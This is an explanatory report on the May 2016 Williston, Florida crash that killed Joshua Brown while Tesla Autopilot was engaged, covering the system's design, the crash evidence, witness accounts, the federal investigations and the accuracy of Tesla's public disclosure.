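# Joshua Brown's fatal Tesla Autopilot crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, and how Tesla disclosed it

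## What was Autopilot in 2016, and what had Joshua Brown shown of it?

Joshua Brown died on May 7, 2016, when his Tesla Model S struck a tractor-trailer that was turning left across US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package, was steering the car and holding its speed. The crash became widely known on June 30, when Tesla disclosed in a blog post titled "A Tragic Loss" that Autopilot had been on. Tesla called it the first known death in a car using Autopilot.

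When Brown crashed in May 2016, Tesla customers had had Autopilot for less than seven months. From October 2014, Tesla sold cars with a $4,250 package of a dozen ultrasonic sensors, a camera, a front radar and digitally controlled brakes, according to *Questions for Tesla Motors about Autopilot* (Quinn, 2016), a university case study of the crash. In October 2015, a wireless software update, Version 7.0, let the 60,000 cars with that package steer and manage their own speed. In its launch post, quoted by GPS World, Tesla compared Autopilot to "the systems that airplane pilots use when conditions are clear" and told drivers that they remained responsible for the car.

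### What the system did

The fullest account of the software in Brown's car is the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the independent US agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate. The car was running firmware version 7.1, in which "Autopilot" mainly meant two functions working together:

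- Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held the speed that the driver had set. When the camera and radar picked up a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane, it braked and followed at a chosen distance, then sped up again once the lane was clear.
- Autosteer steered the car to keep it between the lane markings. A driver could use the cruise control alone, but could switch on Autosteer only when the cruise control was already running.

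This combination is Level 2 on the 0-to-5 automation scale published by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the car monitors the road, and the driver must take over when the car alerts them. Quinn put Autopilot at Level 3, while the federal agencies that examined the crash put it at Level 2. Drivers can easily miss the difference because both kinds of car steer themselves for miles at a time, but a Level 2 car may not warn the driver before a collision.

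Tesla offered Autopilot as a "public beta", meaning unfinished software that customers try out, and it was off by default. In "A Tragic Loss", which WRAL TechWire reprinted, Tesla wrote that owners had to acknowledge the beta status before they could enable Autopilot, and that the acknowledgement included the instruction to "keep your hands on the steering wheel at all times". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls, described a second reminder in the report that closed its investigation, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). Each time the driver activated Autosteer, the display showed a box with instructions to keep hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.

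### The hands-on check

To enforce this, the software checked for torque, the slight turning force that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel. Resting hands were heavy enough to register. The NTSB treated torque as a stand-in for attention, since the sensor couldn't detect where the driver was looking. The car would have counted a driver as engaged if he touched the wheel while reading a phone, but not if he watched the road with his hands in his lap.

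If the car detected no hands for long enough, a series of warnings began. The NTSB gives the order and NHTSA most of the timings:

1. The instrument panel displayed "Hold Steering Wheel".
2. After 15 seconds without a response, a chime sounded.
3. After another 10 seconds, a louder chime sounded.
4. If the driver still did nothing, the panel displayed a final message, "To Maintain Set Speed Place Hands On Steering Wheel".
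5. About five seconds after the louder chime, the car began to slow. It stayed in its lane, came to a full stop there and switched on its hazard lights.

About half a minute passed between the first warning message and the start of braking. The NTSB thought the car would probably come to a full stop only if the driver was incapacitated or completely unresponsive, because any detectable touch on the wheel ended the warnings and let Autopilot continue. Under version 7.1, a driver could end the warnings this way repeatedly. In September 2016, after the crash, Tesla added a lockout for drivers who drew repeated warnings.

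Above 45 mph, the car could run hands-free for one to five minutes before it displayed its first message. The wait was shorter on an open road and longer when the car was following another vehicle. At 65 mph, the car would travel more than five miles in five minutes. At 45 mph and below, it gave no hands-off warning unless it took a curve hard enough to exceed a set limit on sideways acceleration.

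NHTSA and the NTSB disagree about whether the type of road affected the timing of the warnings. NHTSA wrote that it was one of several factors. The NTSB wrote that it made no difference in version 7.1, and that Tesla made it a factor only with the September 2016 update. NHTSA published its report in January 2017, so it may have been describing the newer software. The NTSB's account is the better guide to Brown's car because the agency specified the firmware version.

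### Where Tesla said to use it, and where it worked

Tesla's owner's manual restricted Autosteer more than the software did. It limited Autosteer to use "only on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver", and elsewhere narrowed this to roads that traffic enters and leaves by ramps. It ruled out city streets and described Autosteer as "a hands-on feature". These instructions were in a ten-page section on driver assistance in which the NTSB counted 16 warnings and 4 cautions.

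None of this stopped a driver from switching Autopilot on elsewhere, and NHTSA found that the system did not block its use on any type of road. The software did limit the speed on some roads. Where it could not detect the speed limit, it capped the cruise control at 45 mph and displayed "Driving on a Restricted Road". The driver could press the accelerator to go faster, but the car slowed back to 45 mph once he released it. On a road without a center divider, which the software classed as "non-preferred", it allowed up to 5 mph over the posted limit. On a "preferred" road it allowed up to 90 mph.

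US 27A was a preferred road because it has four lanes and a median, and the software's test was whether there was a divider. But it is not a limited-access road, so it did not meet the manual's test, which was whether traffic could cross. Side roads meet it at ordinary intersections, and trucks turn across it. Tesla told NHTSA that it had designed Autosteer for highways with a center divider and clear lane markings. That description fits US 27A quite well and does not mention ramps.

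There was a similar mismatch at low speed. The manual forbade Autosteer on city streets, where cars mostly travel below 45 mph, but below that speed the car hardly ever prompted the driver to hold the wheel.

One week after the release, MIT Technology Review (2015) reported that owners were taking their hands fully off the wheel on highways, country lanes and suburban streets, which the software allowed despite the instructions. It also reported that videos they had posted to YouTube showed near accidents.

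### Brown's videos

Brown was one of the owners who filmed their Teslas. He was 40, lived in Canton, Ohio, and ran Nexu Innovations, a company that set up internet access in rural areas. He had spent more than a decade in the Navy, where he specialized in disarming explosives and served for a time with SEAL Team 6; press reports generally called him a former Navy SEAL. He named his car Tessy. According to a New York Times profile reprinted in the Las Vegas Sun (2016), his YouTube channel had two dozen Tesla-themed videos, some showing him driving hands-free.

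Brown's Autopilot videos began within a day or so of the release. Quinn lists an introduction to Autopilot dated October 15, 2015, and two more videos dated October 18. One is titled "Tesla v7.0 Autopilot: Showing When It Cant Handle It", and the other is about a "Very Difficult" turn at a railroad track. In a video from the same month, he told viewers that a stretch of curving road would be "very, very difficult for the car to handle", and said he was filming to show them "scenarios where the car does not do well".

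So Brown knew that Autopilot failed in some places, and he looked for them and published what he found. The failures he is on record as filming were steering failures on curves and awkward turns, where an attentive driver sees the car begin to go wrong. It is harder to learn from such tests how the car will respond to a vehicle crossing its path.

He also must have had far more practice with the system than most owners. A later crash investigation for the regulator, NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018), used Tesla's figures from the car's logs to report that Brown had driven 32,565 miles since the October 2015 update, with Autopilot active for 26,376 of them, or 81 percent. A driver can learn from that much use where a system is weak, or that it nearly always works, and the mileage alone doesn't show which Brown learned.

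### The boom-lift truck

The last video on Brown's channel, "Autopilot Saves Model S", made him briefly well known among Tesla owners. He posted the 41-second dashcam clip, filmed on an interstate near Cleveland, on April 5, 2016. In it, a truck carrying a boom lift merges from an interstate joining on the left, then keeps moving right, toward an exit ramp and into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla shifts to the right, and the truck passes in front of it.

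Brown also described the incident in writing, and Lucchesi's *Elon Musk Shares Video of Tesla Model S Autopilot Avoiding Highway Collision* quoted him at length. Brown wrote that he "actually wasn't watching that direction" and that Tessy, his car, was "on duty with autopilot engaged". He said he noticed the danger when the car sounded its "immediately take over" chime and swerved right. He then took the wheel, which he said viewers could see as a small "blip in the steering", but heavy traffic behind kept him from slowing down more. He wrote that he had tested the car's sensors and software a lot but never its side collision avoidance, and that he was "VERY impressed".

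In another comment that Lucchesi quoted, Brown explained that if he had not responded, the car would have put on its hazard lights, slowed and stopped. "It told me to take over as soon as it sensed the collision," he wrote. The stop he describes is much like the last stage of the hands-on warnings. His account of the alert is closer to Level 3, in which the car detects a danger and then alerts the driver to take over. That may be an accurate account of what happened on April 5, but drivers could not generally count on Autopilot to do this.

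Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, shared the video on Twitter on April 17, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Driver in fatal Tesla autopilot crash was 'very impressed'*, and it then spread widely. It had 1.7 million views when Jalopnik reported on it in *Man Killed In Self-Driving Tesla Recorded Video Of Autopilot Saving Him*, after the news of Brown's death. The April articles by Lucchesi and others gave no view count, so it is unclear how many of those views came before that news.

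The press mostly accepted Brown's account, and some of it went further than he had. Brown claimed that Autopilot had saved the car from a side collision. The Drive's *Watch This Tesla's Autopilot Save a Driver's Life* credited "ever-vigilant" sensors with saving his life, although it mentioned that he had not been looking toward the truck. Sohail, in *Tesla Autopilot Saves A Driver From A Terrible Collision*, wrote that Brown might not have survived without the software. Before Musk's tweet, Electrek, an electric-car news site, had presented the clip as a great example of Tesla's "auto emergency steering".

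The clip is weaker evidence than these headlines suggest. It shows the truck moving and the Tesla moving to the right, but the dashcam pointed at the road, so it didn't record the driver's hands or the instrument panel. Viewers therefore can't tell whether the car swerved, Brown swerved, or the car began a small correction that Brown completed. Brown's account is the only evidence for the order of events. He volunteered the unflattering detail that he had been looking elsewhere, which counts in favor of his honesty, but he also admired the car and was describing something that lasted only a few seconds.

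The car's known equipment does not settle the question either. Tesla advertised that its steering could help avoid collisions from the sides, so the swerve Brown described was something the company said the car could do. But NHTSA's crash investigators listed a side collision warning and lane keeping among the car's functions, and no separate emergency steering. The chime is ambiguous too. NHTSA's 2017 closing report described a "Take Over Immediately" alert that sounded when the car crossed a lane line with no hands detected, within 40 seconds of the driver overriding Autosteer or failing to activate it. If that was the alert on April 5, it may have had nothing to do with the truck. But NHTSA did not call this the only trigger, and the software may have been different that day, since the car received its final firmware sometime in April. The car's log could have resolved the question, but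 none of the April coverage used it.

At the time, hardly anyone seems to have questioned Brown's claim that Autopilot had saved him. One Electrek reader asked whether the horn in the clip had sounded by itself, but Brown wrote in his full description that he had honked it. Open reservations appeared only after his death, when Jalopnik repeated the claim and added, "At least, that's how he described it."

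Even if Brown was right about every detail, the incident in his video differed from the Florida crash. The truck in the video was traveling the same way as his car and drifted toward it from the side, while the trailer in Florida was crossing in front of him, which the car's automatic emergency braking was not designed to handle. The video is more relevant to how he drove. Not looking left at one moment doesn't necessarily mean a driver is inattentive, and anyone can miss a merging truck. But Brown described the car as the one "on duty", although the manual made that the driver's job.

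## What happened on US 27A, and whose account holds up?

Brown had spent the first week of May with family in Orlando. On Saturday, May 7, he left at about 10 a.m., stopped in Ocala to charge the car and drove on to a job in Cedar Key, on Florida's Gulf coast. His next job was in North Carolina. He left Cedar Key at 3:55 p.m. and hit the truck at 4:36 p.m.

These times come from the car's log, which is the best evidence of how Brown drove. Its main weakness is that the NTSB could not check it independently, because the agency needed Tesla's help and Tesla's own software to read it. No such record exists for the truck. Its engine computer could store operating data, but the data from the crash became unavailable when someone moved the truck the next day.

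### The last 41 minutes

Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time, according to the NTSB, the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times. Six of those warnings continued to the first chime, but none reached the second, louder one.

NHTSA's crash investigators calculated that Brown took 16 seconds on average to respond to the written message. A chime sounded 15 seconds after the message appeared, so he was apparently waiting for it or not looking at the instrument panel. He had driven much the same way all day. In almost three and a half hours of Autopilot driving, the car detected his hands for under three minutes and displayed the message 36 times. He had not left everything to the car, though, since he braked 56 times that day.

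Brown had publicly described his habit of driving without hands. *After Fatal Autopilot Crash, Laptop, DVD Player Found in Tesla* (Dooley, 2016) quotes a video in which he acknowledged Tesla's instruction to hold the wheel, then explained that he drove "really actually hands free" with his knees up. He said this let him take control very quickly if anything went wrong. The 25 seconds therefore show that he ignored the instruction, but not where he was looking.

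Brown spent most of the trip on State Road 24, a two-lane road with a 60 mph limit. For almost 29 minutes he had the cruise control set to 70, though the software allowed only 65. In Bronson he slowed almost to a stop, took over from Autopilot and turned right onto US 27A. He switched Autopilot back on 6.2 minutes and 6.7 miles before the crash. Once the road became a divided highway, he set the speed to 65 mph, the legal limit, then raised it three times over the next three minutes. The last increase, to 74 mph, came 1 minute 51 seconds before the collision.

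That was Brown's last recorded action. He did not brake, steer or adjust Autopilot again. NHTSA found that the car gave no hands-off warnings after Bronson, in the final six minutes of the drive, although it detected his hands on the wheel for only three seconds of that time. The agency wrote that the car also counted use of the speed-setting stalk as a sign of engagement, so his speed changes may have delayed the next warning. Those changes also indicate that he was awake and paying some attention to the car less than two minutes before he died.

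### The collision

US 27A is straight at the crash site, with a median wide enough for a truck to wait in. A local road, NE 140th Court, joins it from the south at an intersection without a traffic light. Eastbound drivers come over a low crest and descend a gentle slope toward the intersection.

Frank Baressi, a 62-year-old owner-operator, was driving west, pulling a 53-foot refrigerated trailer that held 16 pallets of produce. He moved into the left-turn lane, then turned across the median and the two eastbound lanes toward NE 140th Court. Brown's Tesla, in the right-hand eastbound lane, struck the right side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath. The trailer's lower edge sheared off the roof, and Brown, who was wearing his seat belt, died of head injuries.

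The impact slowed the car by only about 10 mph, which is probably why the airbags did not deploy then. According to the NTSB, the car traveled about 910 feet after the collision. It left the road on the right, crossed a drainage culvert, broke through two wire fences and snapped a utility pole. The airbags deployed at the pole, 8.4 seconds after the car hit the trailer. The car then spun and stopped in the front yard of a house. Baressi was unhurt.

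### How long the drivers could see each other

The NTSB calculated a sight distance of 1,132 feet from the crest of the hill to the area of impact. A car at 74 mph covers that distance in about 10.4 seconds. The agency concluded that either driver had time to prevent the crash.

But 10.4 seconds is an upper limit. It is measured from when the Tesla reached the crest rather than when the truck began to turn, and a driver has no reason to brake for a truck that is still waiting in the median. NHTSA's investigators came up with shorter times. In December 2016 they parked a rental truck in the median crossover, where Baressi said he had stopped, and drove a sedan toward it to record what the sedan's driver could see. The table converts NHTSA's and the NTSB's distances to seconds at Brown's speed.

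| Point on the eastbound approach | Distance from impact or intersection | Time at 74 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Driver begins to see the truck (NHTSA) | 1,447 feet | 13.3 seconds |
| Calculated sight distance (NTSB) | 1,132 feet | 10.4 seconds |
| Driver sees the whole truck (NHTSA) | 958 feet | 8.8 seconds |
| Driver sees the whole truck and the intersection (NHTSA) | 807 feet | 7.4 seconds |
| Crest as a driver perceives it (NHTSA) | 740 feet | 6.8 seconds |

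NHTSA rounded the distance for a full view of the truck and intersection down to 787 feet, and so estimated that Brown had that view for about 7.25 seconds. The road surface was visible from farther away. *Special Crash Investigations Program* (Herrera, 2018) reported that the test driver could first see a two-foot traffic cone near the point of impact from about 1,073 feet.

Investigators had to estimate the truck's movement. NHTSA assumed that Baressi stopped in the crossover and then accelerated at 0.11 g, which is typical of a loaded truck, and calculated that he needed 6.3 to 7.3 seconds to reach the point of impact. By this estimate, the truck started to move at about the time Brown came over the perceived crest, which gave him around seven seconds to notice that it was crossing.

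That was still enough to stop. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.7 g, which is hard but ordinary braking on dry asphalt, can stop from 74 mph in about 530 feet. Brown probably didn't need to stop completely. The car hit the truck, which was just under 72 feet long, about 45 feet behind its front end. If NHTSA's estimate of the truck's speed, 15 to 18 mph, is about right, the rest of the trailer would have cleared his path in little more than a second.

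### Baressi's accounts of the turn

The same measurements count against Baressi. In NHTSA's test, the driver in the truck could see the whole sedan when it was 1,184 feet from the point of impact, or 10.9 seconds away at Brown's speed. If the truck needed at most 7.3 seconds, the Tesla was in full view for at least three seconds before Baressi pulled out. If he rolled through the median without stopping, the turn took less time and the Tesla was closer when he began it. The road could have been clear when he started only if he accelerated much more slowly than NHTSA assumed.

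Baressi gave several versions of what he saw. He told the Associated Press that the Tesla "went so fast through my trailer I didn't see him" (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Details released in fatal crash involving Tesla in self-driving mode*). At about the same time, Reuters quoted him as saying he saw the Tesla approach in the left lane, then move into the right lane and hit his trailer (Otago Daily Times, *Was driver killed in autopilot crash watching a 'Harry Potter' movie?*).

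The truck driver refused to give the police a formal statement and declined to speak to the NTSB, but he talked to NHTSA's investigators twice. In the first interview, he said he had not seen the Tesla before the crash. In the second, he said he had stopped in the median, let an eastbound vehicle pass, seen nothing else coming and pulled out. He said the Tesla then came over the crest, and he judged he had time to finish the turn.

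The car's log contradicts the lane change that Baressi described to Reuters, because it recorded no meaningful steering movement in the last 1 minute 51 seconds. It also offers no support for his account of a passing vehicle, since the Tesla detected no vehicle ahead of it for the final minute and a half. NHTSA concluded that this vehicle was probably in the other lane, beyond the Tesla's detection range of about 670 feet, or nonexistent. The Tesla was traveling at 74 mph, which was 9 mph over the limit but hardly too fast to see. When investigators measured traffic there that August, 85 percent of it was moving at 69 mph or less. A woman told police that the Tesla had passed her about a mile before the intersection while she was doing 85 mph, but the log rules that out too.

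A motorist driving behind the truck gave a more consistent account. The Florida Highway Patrol recorded an interview with him ten days after the crash, well before the press took an interest, and the NTSB interviewed him in July. He said that the Tesla came over the crest before the truck began its turn, and that he watched the car for several seconds until the trailer blocked his view. He thought the Tesla's driver would have to slow down. He could not tell whether the truck had stopped in the turn lane or was creeping forward. The NTSB estimated that he was about a quarter of a mile back.

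The NTSB does not name this man, but he is almost certainly Terence Mulligan, who told Reuters that he was driving west behind the truck when he spotted the Tesla. Insurance Journal's *Report Offers Details But No Finding of Cause of Tesla Crash* (2017) identifies Mulligan as a witness who saw the impact and spoke to NTSB investigators. The two accounts should therefore count as one. Mulligan's account fits the sight-line measurements better than any of Baressi's versions, and he had no stake in who was at fault.

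### Was Brown watching a film?

Baressi also told the Associated Press that Brown was "playing 'Harry Potter' on the TV screen" and that the film "was still playing when he died." He admitted he had heard the film but not seen it. He can't have heard it as the car went under his trailer at 74 mph, so he must have heard it at the wreck, which came to rest about 900 feet away, or learned of it from someone else.

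In Fortune's *DVD Player Found In Tesla Car In May Crash* (2016), Baressi's lawyer, Paul Weekley, said that another witness, a man who reached the scene immediately after the crash, had seen a Harry Potter video playing. Weekley added that he could not verify this. Dooley reported, also from Weekley, that the witness had told Baressi about the film after running past the car. Weekley did not name the witness.

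Robert VanKavelaar, who owned the yard where Brown's car stopped, told Reuters that he walked up to the car about 15 minutes after the crash and heard a DVD player. A state trooper told him the film's title. Mulligan, who said he had reached the car before any trooper, told Reuters that "there was no movie playing" and no music. The accounts are hard to reconcile, because a player that was silent when Mulligan arrived is unlikely to have started by itself before VanKavelaar got there.

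Tesla responded that the Model S touchscreen could not play videos, which rules out a film on the car's own screen but not one on a separate device. Sergeant Kim Montes of the Highway Patrol then said that the car had contained a portable DVD player, and the patrol later said there had also been a laptop and a laptop mount. According to a Reuters report quoted by Electrek, Montes said that neither device was running after the crash and that investigators couldn't tell whether Brown was using either when he hit the truck. That weakens the part of VanKavelaar's story that came from a trooper.

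Federal investigators did not settle the matter, and NHTSA disputed that there had been a DVD player. NHTSA said in its 2018 report that neither the police nor its own investigators found one when they inspected the car. They did find an Asus laptop with a disc drive, but no discs or cases. The laptop was probably in a mount attached to the front passenger seat, on the side nearer the door, so Brown could not have swung it in front of him, though he might have been able to see the screen. Someone may have removed a player before NHTSA inspected the car in late June, since a second laptop had already gone back to the family, but that would not explain why the police did not find it.

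The NTSB examined Brown's phone and two laptops, along with several other devices from his work. It found no evidence that any of them had been in use, but the phone and one laptop were too damaged for a conclusive result. His phone records showed no calls or texts near the time of the crash.

NHTSA found one physical sign that might suggest distraction. Brown's injuries indicated that his head was turned to the right, the side the laptop was on. The truck's cab was also on that side by the moment of impact. NHTSA drew no conclusion about his attention from this.

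After the NTSB published its evidence in June 2017, the family's lawyer, Jack Landskroner, told Reuters that reports of a film were "unequivocally false," according to Fortune (2017). That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. Nobody has shown that a film was playing, and the witness who probably reached the car first said that none was, but the damaged laptop leaves some room for doubt. Some of the press had treated the film as fact from the start. The Detroit Free Press' *Tesla driver watched 'Harry Potter' movie as he crashed, witness says* (2016) opened by saying that Brown was watching one, and only later mentioned that Baressi had not seen it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog that holds a copy of the article, lists the crash under a title ending "while Watching Movie."

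### The blood test and the citation

Paramedics drew Baressi's blood about an hour and a half after the crash, and it contained 3.1 nanograms per milliliter of THC, the main psychoactive compound in marijuana. The result proves that he had used the drug, but not when. In one study the NTSB cited, smokers averaged 1.2 nanograms three hours after they began a marijuana cigarette. In another, regular users still had up to 2 nanograms after a week without the drug. The trooper who oversaw the blood draw saw no signs of impairment, and the NTSB could not determine whether Baressi was impaired at the time of the crash.

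The truck driver's phone use is less likely to have contributed to the crash. He had 15 phone conversations while driving that day, but the last ended 25 minutes before the crash, and the NTSB found no sign that his phone distracted him during the turn.

In December 2016 the Highway Patrol cited Baressi for failure to yield the right of way, a noncriminal traffic violation. The state's attorney had considered the THC result. Under Florida law, Baressi had to give way to oncoming traffic however fast he thought it was coming.

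### The NTSB's finding of probable cause

In September 2017 the NTSB named both drivers in its finding of probable cause. It found that Baressi failed to yield, and that Brown did not react to the truck because he was inattentive "due to overreliance on vehicle automation." The agency also named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the design let Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. The NTSB has no power to decide legal liability.

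The NTSB's finding that Brown was inattentive because he relied too much on Autopilot is less certain than it sounds. Elsewhere in its report, the NTSB wrote that it could not determine the reason for his inattention. Both statements can be true if overreliance explains why he felt able to stop watching the road, and the unknown reason is whatever he was doing instead. His long stretches with his hands off the wheel are indirect evidence of overreliance. His failure to respond to a truck that was in plain view for about seven seconds is much stronger evidence that he wasn't watching.

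The finding about design is better supported because it depends on what the software allowed. Autopilot ran for 37 minutes on two roads where traffic could cross, and it detected Brown's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Automotive Fleet reported that Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, blamed human error and "the lack of sufficient system safeguards." In a separate statement, another board member, Christopher Hart, called the owner's manual ambiguous about where drivers could use Autosteer, since US 27A is arguably a highway.

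## Did a white trailer against a bright sky explain why the car did not brake?

"A Tragic Loss", Tesla's first public account of the crash, said the car did not brake because neither Autopilot nor Brown "noticed the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". The full text, in Electrek's *A fatal Tesla Autopilot accident prompts an evaluation by NHTSA*, also claims that Autopilot's death rate compared well with ordinary driving, that the impact involved "extremely rare circumstances", that the car checked for the driver's hands on the wheel, and that Autopilot had brought a "statistically significant improvement in safety".

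The car probably would not have braked for the truck in any light, because Tesla had built its emergency braking to recognize vehicles ahead in the same lane. The camera may also have failed to distinguish the white trailer from the bright sky.

### The light on US 27A

The weather was clear, and according to the NTSB the sun was high and behind the car. A calculation from the date, time and place puts it about 45 degrees above the horizon, almost due west. The motorist behind the truck, who was driving west toward the sun, said that glare was not a problem.

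This rules out glare, but not the low contrast Tesla had described. The sun lit the side of the trailer facing the Tesla. A sunlit white panel can blend into a pale sky or stand out against a blue one, and the weather records don't show which the camera picked up.

Tesla's account of what the camera missed is an inference that investigators could not check. The car's log contains no sign that the system detected the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object, and does not record why. Pictures from the camera might have shown whether Tesla's explanation was right, but the NTSB found that those recovered from the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event.

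The white trailer against a bright sky is an even weaker explanation for why Brown himself did not brake. The log recorded what he did with the controls but not what he saw. He had about seven seconds to notice the truck crossing, and NHTSA wrote that the crash appeared to involve "a period of extended distraction". A driver watching the road could also have noticed the truck's cab, wheels and movement, however pale the trailer was.

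### Why the camera and radar had to agree

The car's automatic emergency braking combined a forward camera with a radar, and it could respond to two kinds of obstacle:

- **Vehicles ahead in the same lane.** The camera used a processing chip, the EyeQ3, from the Israeli company Mobileye. It classified vehicles with the help of a large set of images of their rear ends.
- **Unidentified objects.** When the cruise control was on, the car could also brake for something in its path that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle. It did so only if the radar detected the object too.

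The trailer did not qualify as a vehicle. NHTSA wrote that the side of a tractor-trailer would not be a "true" target in the camera's image set, and that the radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, which the truck was not doing. The car could therefore brake only under the rule for unidentified objects, and the trailer's white color could have mattered there. If the camera did not distinguish the trailer from the sky, the car would not brake, regardless of what the radar detected.

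Engineers require this agreement because a car that brakes hard on a highway for a false alarm, such as a harmless sign, may be hit from behind. But a bright sky does not interfere with radar, as Raj Rajkumar, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out to the Associated Press. The trailer's color therefore can't explain why the radar did not help.

On June 30, just after the news came out, Elon Musk gave a separate reason why the car did not brake, tweeting that the radar "tunes out" objects such as overhead road signs so that the car does not stop unnecessarily. The tweet later disappeared, but the Associated Press described it in a July report that CBS News published as *Tesla Working On Autopilot Radar Changes After Crash*. Experts took the tweet to mean that the radar had probably overlooked the trailer.

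### Mobileye's statement and Tesla's reply

The day after Tesla's post, Electrek published a statement from Dan Galves, Mobileye's chief communications officer. He said that current automatic emergency braking was designed specifically to prevent rear-end collisions, while this crash involved "a laterally crossing vehicle". Mobileye planned to detect vehicles turning across a car's path from 2018, and Europe's car safety ratings would include that ability from 2020.

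Tesla replied that it had designed Autopilot in-house from many components, some of them its own. It said that since January 2016 the car had braked for any "interruption of the ground plane", meaning anything that blocked the view of the road surface ahead, if the radar signal was consistent with it. It blamed this crash on the trailer's high white side and a radar reflection much like that of an overhead sign.

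The two statements are compatible, because Mobileye was describing how the car recognized other vehicles and Tesla was describing the fallback for unidentified objects. But Tesla's reply changed the explanation it had given the day before, adding the radar and citing the trailer's height as well as its color. Height matters because a camera can see the road under a high trailer, between the wheels.

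The fallback also had little time to work. NHTSA estimated that the truck was traveling at 15 to 18 mph, so its front end would have crossed the Tesla's path only about two seconds before the impact.

Tesla's later changes focused on the radar. In July, Musk tweeted that the company was working to "decouple" it from the cameras. In September, Fortune (2016) quoted him as saying that Tesla was confident the radar would detect "anything metallic or dense" and start braking. These changes suggest that Tesla saw the need for the sensors to agree as a weakness, but they do not prove that the radar was at fault in May.

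### NHTSA's tests

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. It had asked a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers about their automatic emergency braking, and none said that its systems through the 2016 model year were designed to brake for a vehicle crossing the car's path.

The industry had known about this limit for years. An NHTSA-sponsored research project tried crossing-path tests and reported in 2011 that the braking systems usually recognized the target "very late or not at all". It also warned that tuning the systems for such crashes could cause more false activations.

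NHTSA ran its own track tests shortly after Brown's crash. *A Test Track Evaluation of Tesla Model S and Mercedes C300* (Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) describes driving the two cars at a soft artificial vehicle, which turned left across the car's path in some trials and drove straight across in others. The researchers timed some trials to be near misses and others to end in a collision unless the car braked.

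The Tesla hit the target in all 15 of its collision trials and never gave a warning. The Mercedes hit the target in all 13 of its own and did not brake automatically. It sounded a warning in four, at most 0.9 seconds before impact. Both cars had avoided most of the rear-end collisions in the same program.

The test cars traveled at only 15 to 35 mph, so the trials did not recreate Brown's crash. But they show that a Model S running the same generation of software could fail to respond to crossing traffic when no high white trailer was involved.

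NHTSA found that the system had performed as designed and was in line with the rest of the industry. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety-related defect existed.

### "Did not notice" and "not designed to identify"

The NTSB concluded that the car's automation "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck crossing the car's path". In its June 30 post, Tesla disclosed that the system had not identified the truck, but not that it wasn't designed to. If the system was not built for crossing traffic, drivers could not count on it at any intersection, in any weather, whereas poor contrast alone would have been a concern only with pale trailers under bright skies.

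Forkenbrock and colleagues noted that Tesla's manual did not specify whether the emergency braking could respond to crossing traffic, whereas the Mercedes manual indicated that its system did not. NHTSA found that BMW's manual also warned that its cruise control would not slow for cross traffic. The agency described Tesla's information as "perhaps not as specific as it could be".

A very similar crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida, on March 1, 2019, when a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer that was crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. It was about 6:17 a.m., almost half an hour before sunrise, so this type of crash can happen without a bright sky. The case is only weak evidence of what Brown's camera picked up, because the Model 3 had a different camera system and a trailer can also be hard to see in half-light.

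### Were the circumstances "extremely rare"?

Tesla used this phrase to describe how the car went under the trailer. This was the first death of exactly this kind involving Autopilot, but what led to it, a truck turning across a highway at an intersection without a traffic light, is common.

The NTSB cited research that put intersection crashes at 36 percent of all crashes. Another study it cited ranked 17 kinds of heavy-truck crash that communication between vehicles might prevent. Crashes between vehicles on straight crossing paths at intersections without signals ranked second in cost, at $3.8 billion a year. The ten miles of US 27A around the crash site had 84 crashes in five years. Four were fatal, and three of the nonfatal ones happened at the same intersection.

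Tesla's sensors had missed a high trailer before Brown's crash. Electrek called the crash a "freak accident", but in the same article compared it to a recent low-speed incident in which the sensors missed a trailer because of its height and it hit the windshield of a Model S. Tesla said the driver in that incident had activated Summon, a feature that moves the car without anyone in it.

Tesla also wrote that if Brown had hit the front or rear of the trailer, "even at high speed", the car's crash protection would likely have prevented serious injury. It cited "numerous other similar incidents" but gave no details. The NTSB considered whether guards along the trailer's side might have stopped the car from going under. It concluded that they were unlikely to have improved the outcome much, because guards built to stop cars are typically tested at 35 mph and Brown was traveling at 74 mph.

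### The safeguards

Tesla described its warnings accurately in the post, but "frequent checks" overstated what Brown's car did. On his last trip, the software let him go almost six minutes between alerts without detecting his hands on the wheel.

NHTSA and the NTSB judged this design differently. NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had foreseen that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated. NHTSA wrote that the company's measures appeared to have addressed any unreasonable risk, but the NTSB concluded that monitoring the steering wheel was "not an effective method of ensuring driver engagement".

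The agencies disagreed partly because NHTSA was looking for a legal defect and the NTSB was looking for ways to prevent another crash. But NHTSA itself called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable", and wrote that manufacturers must design with the inattentive driver in mind. The record of Brown's trip fits the NTSB's conclusion better.

### One death in 130 million miles

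Tesla wrote that Brown's death was the first known in just over 130 million miles driven with Autopilot active. It compared this with one death every 94 million miles in the United States and one about every 60 million worldwide. Readers could easily conclude that Autopilot was safer than ordinary driving.

A single death can't support that conclusion. We used the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. For one observed death, the 95 percent interval for the expected number is about 0.025 to 5.6. Dividing 130 million miles by those figures puts the true rate between one death per 23 million miles and one per 5 billion. The US average of one per 94 million is well inside that range.

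A system as deadly as the US average would have one death or none in 130 million miles about 60 percent of the time. A second death in the same distance would have cut Tesla's figure to 65 million miles per death, which is worse than the US average.

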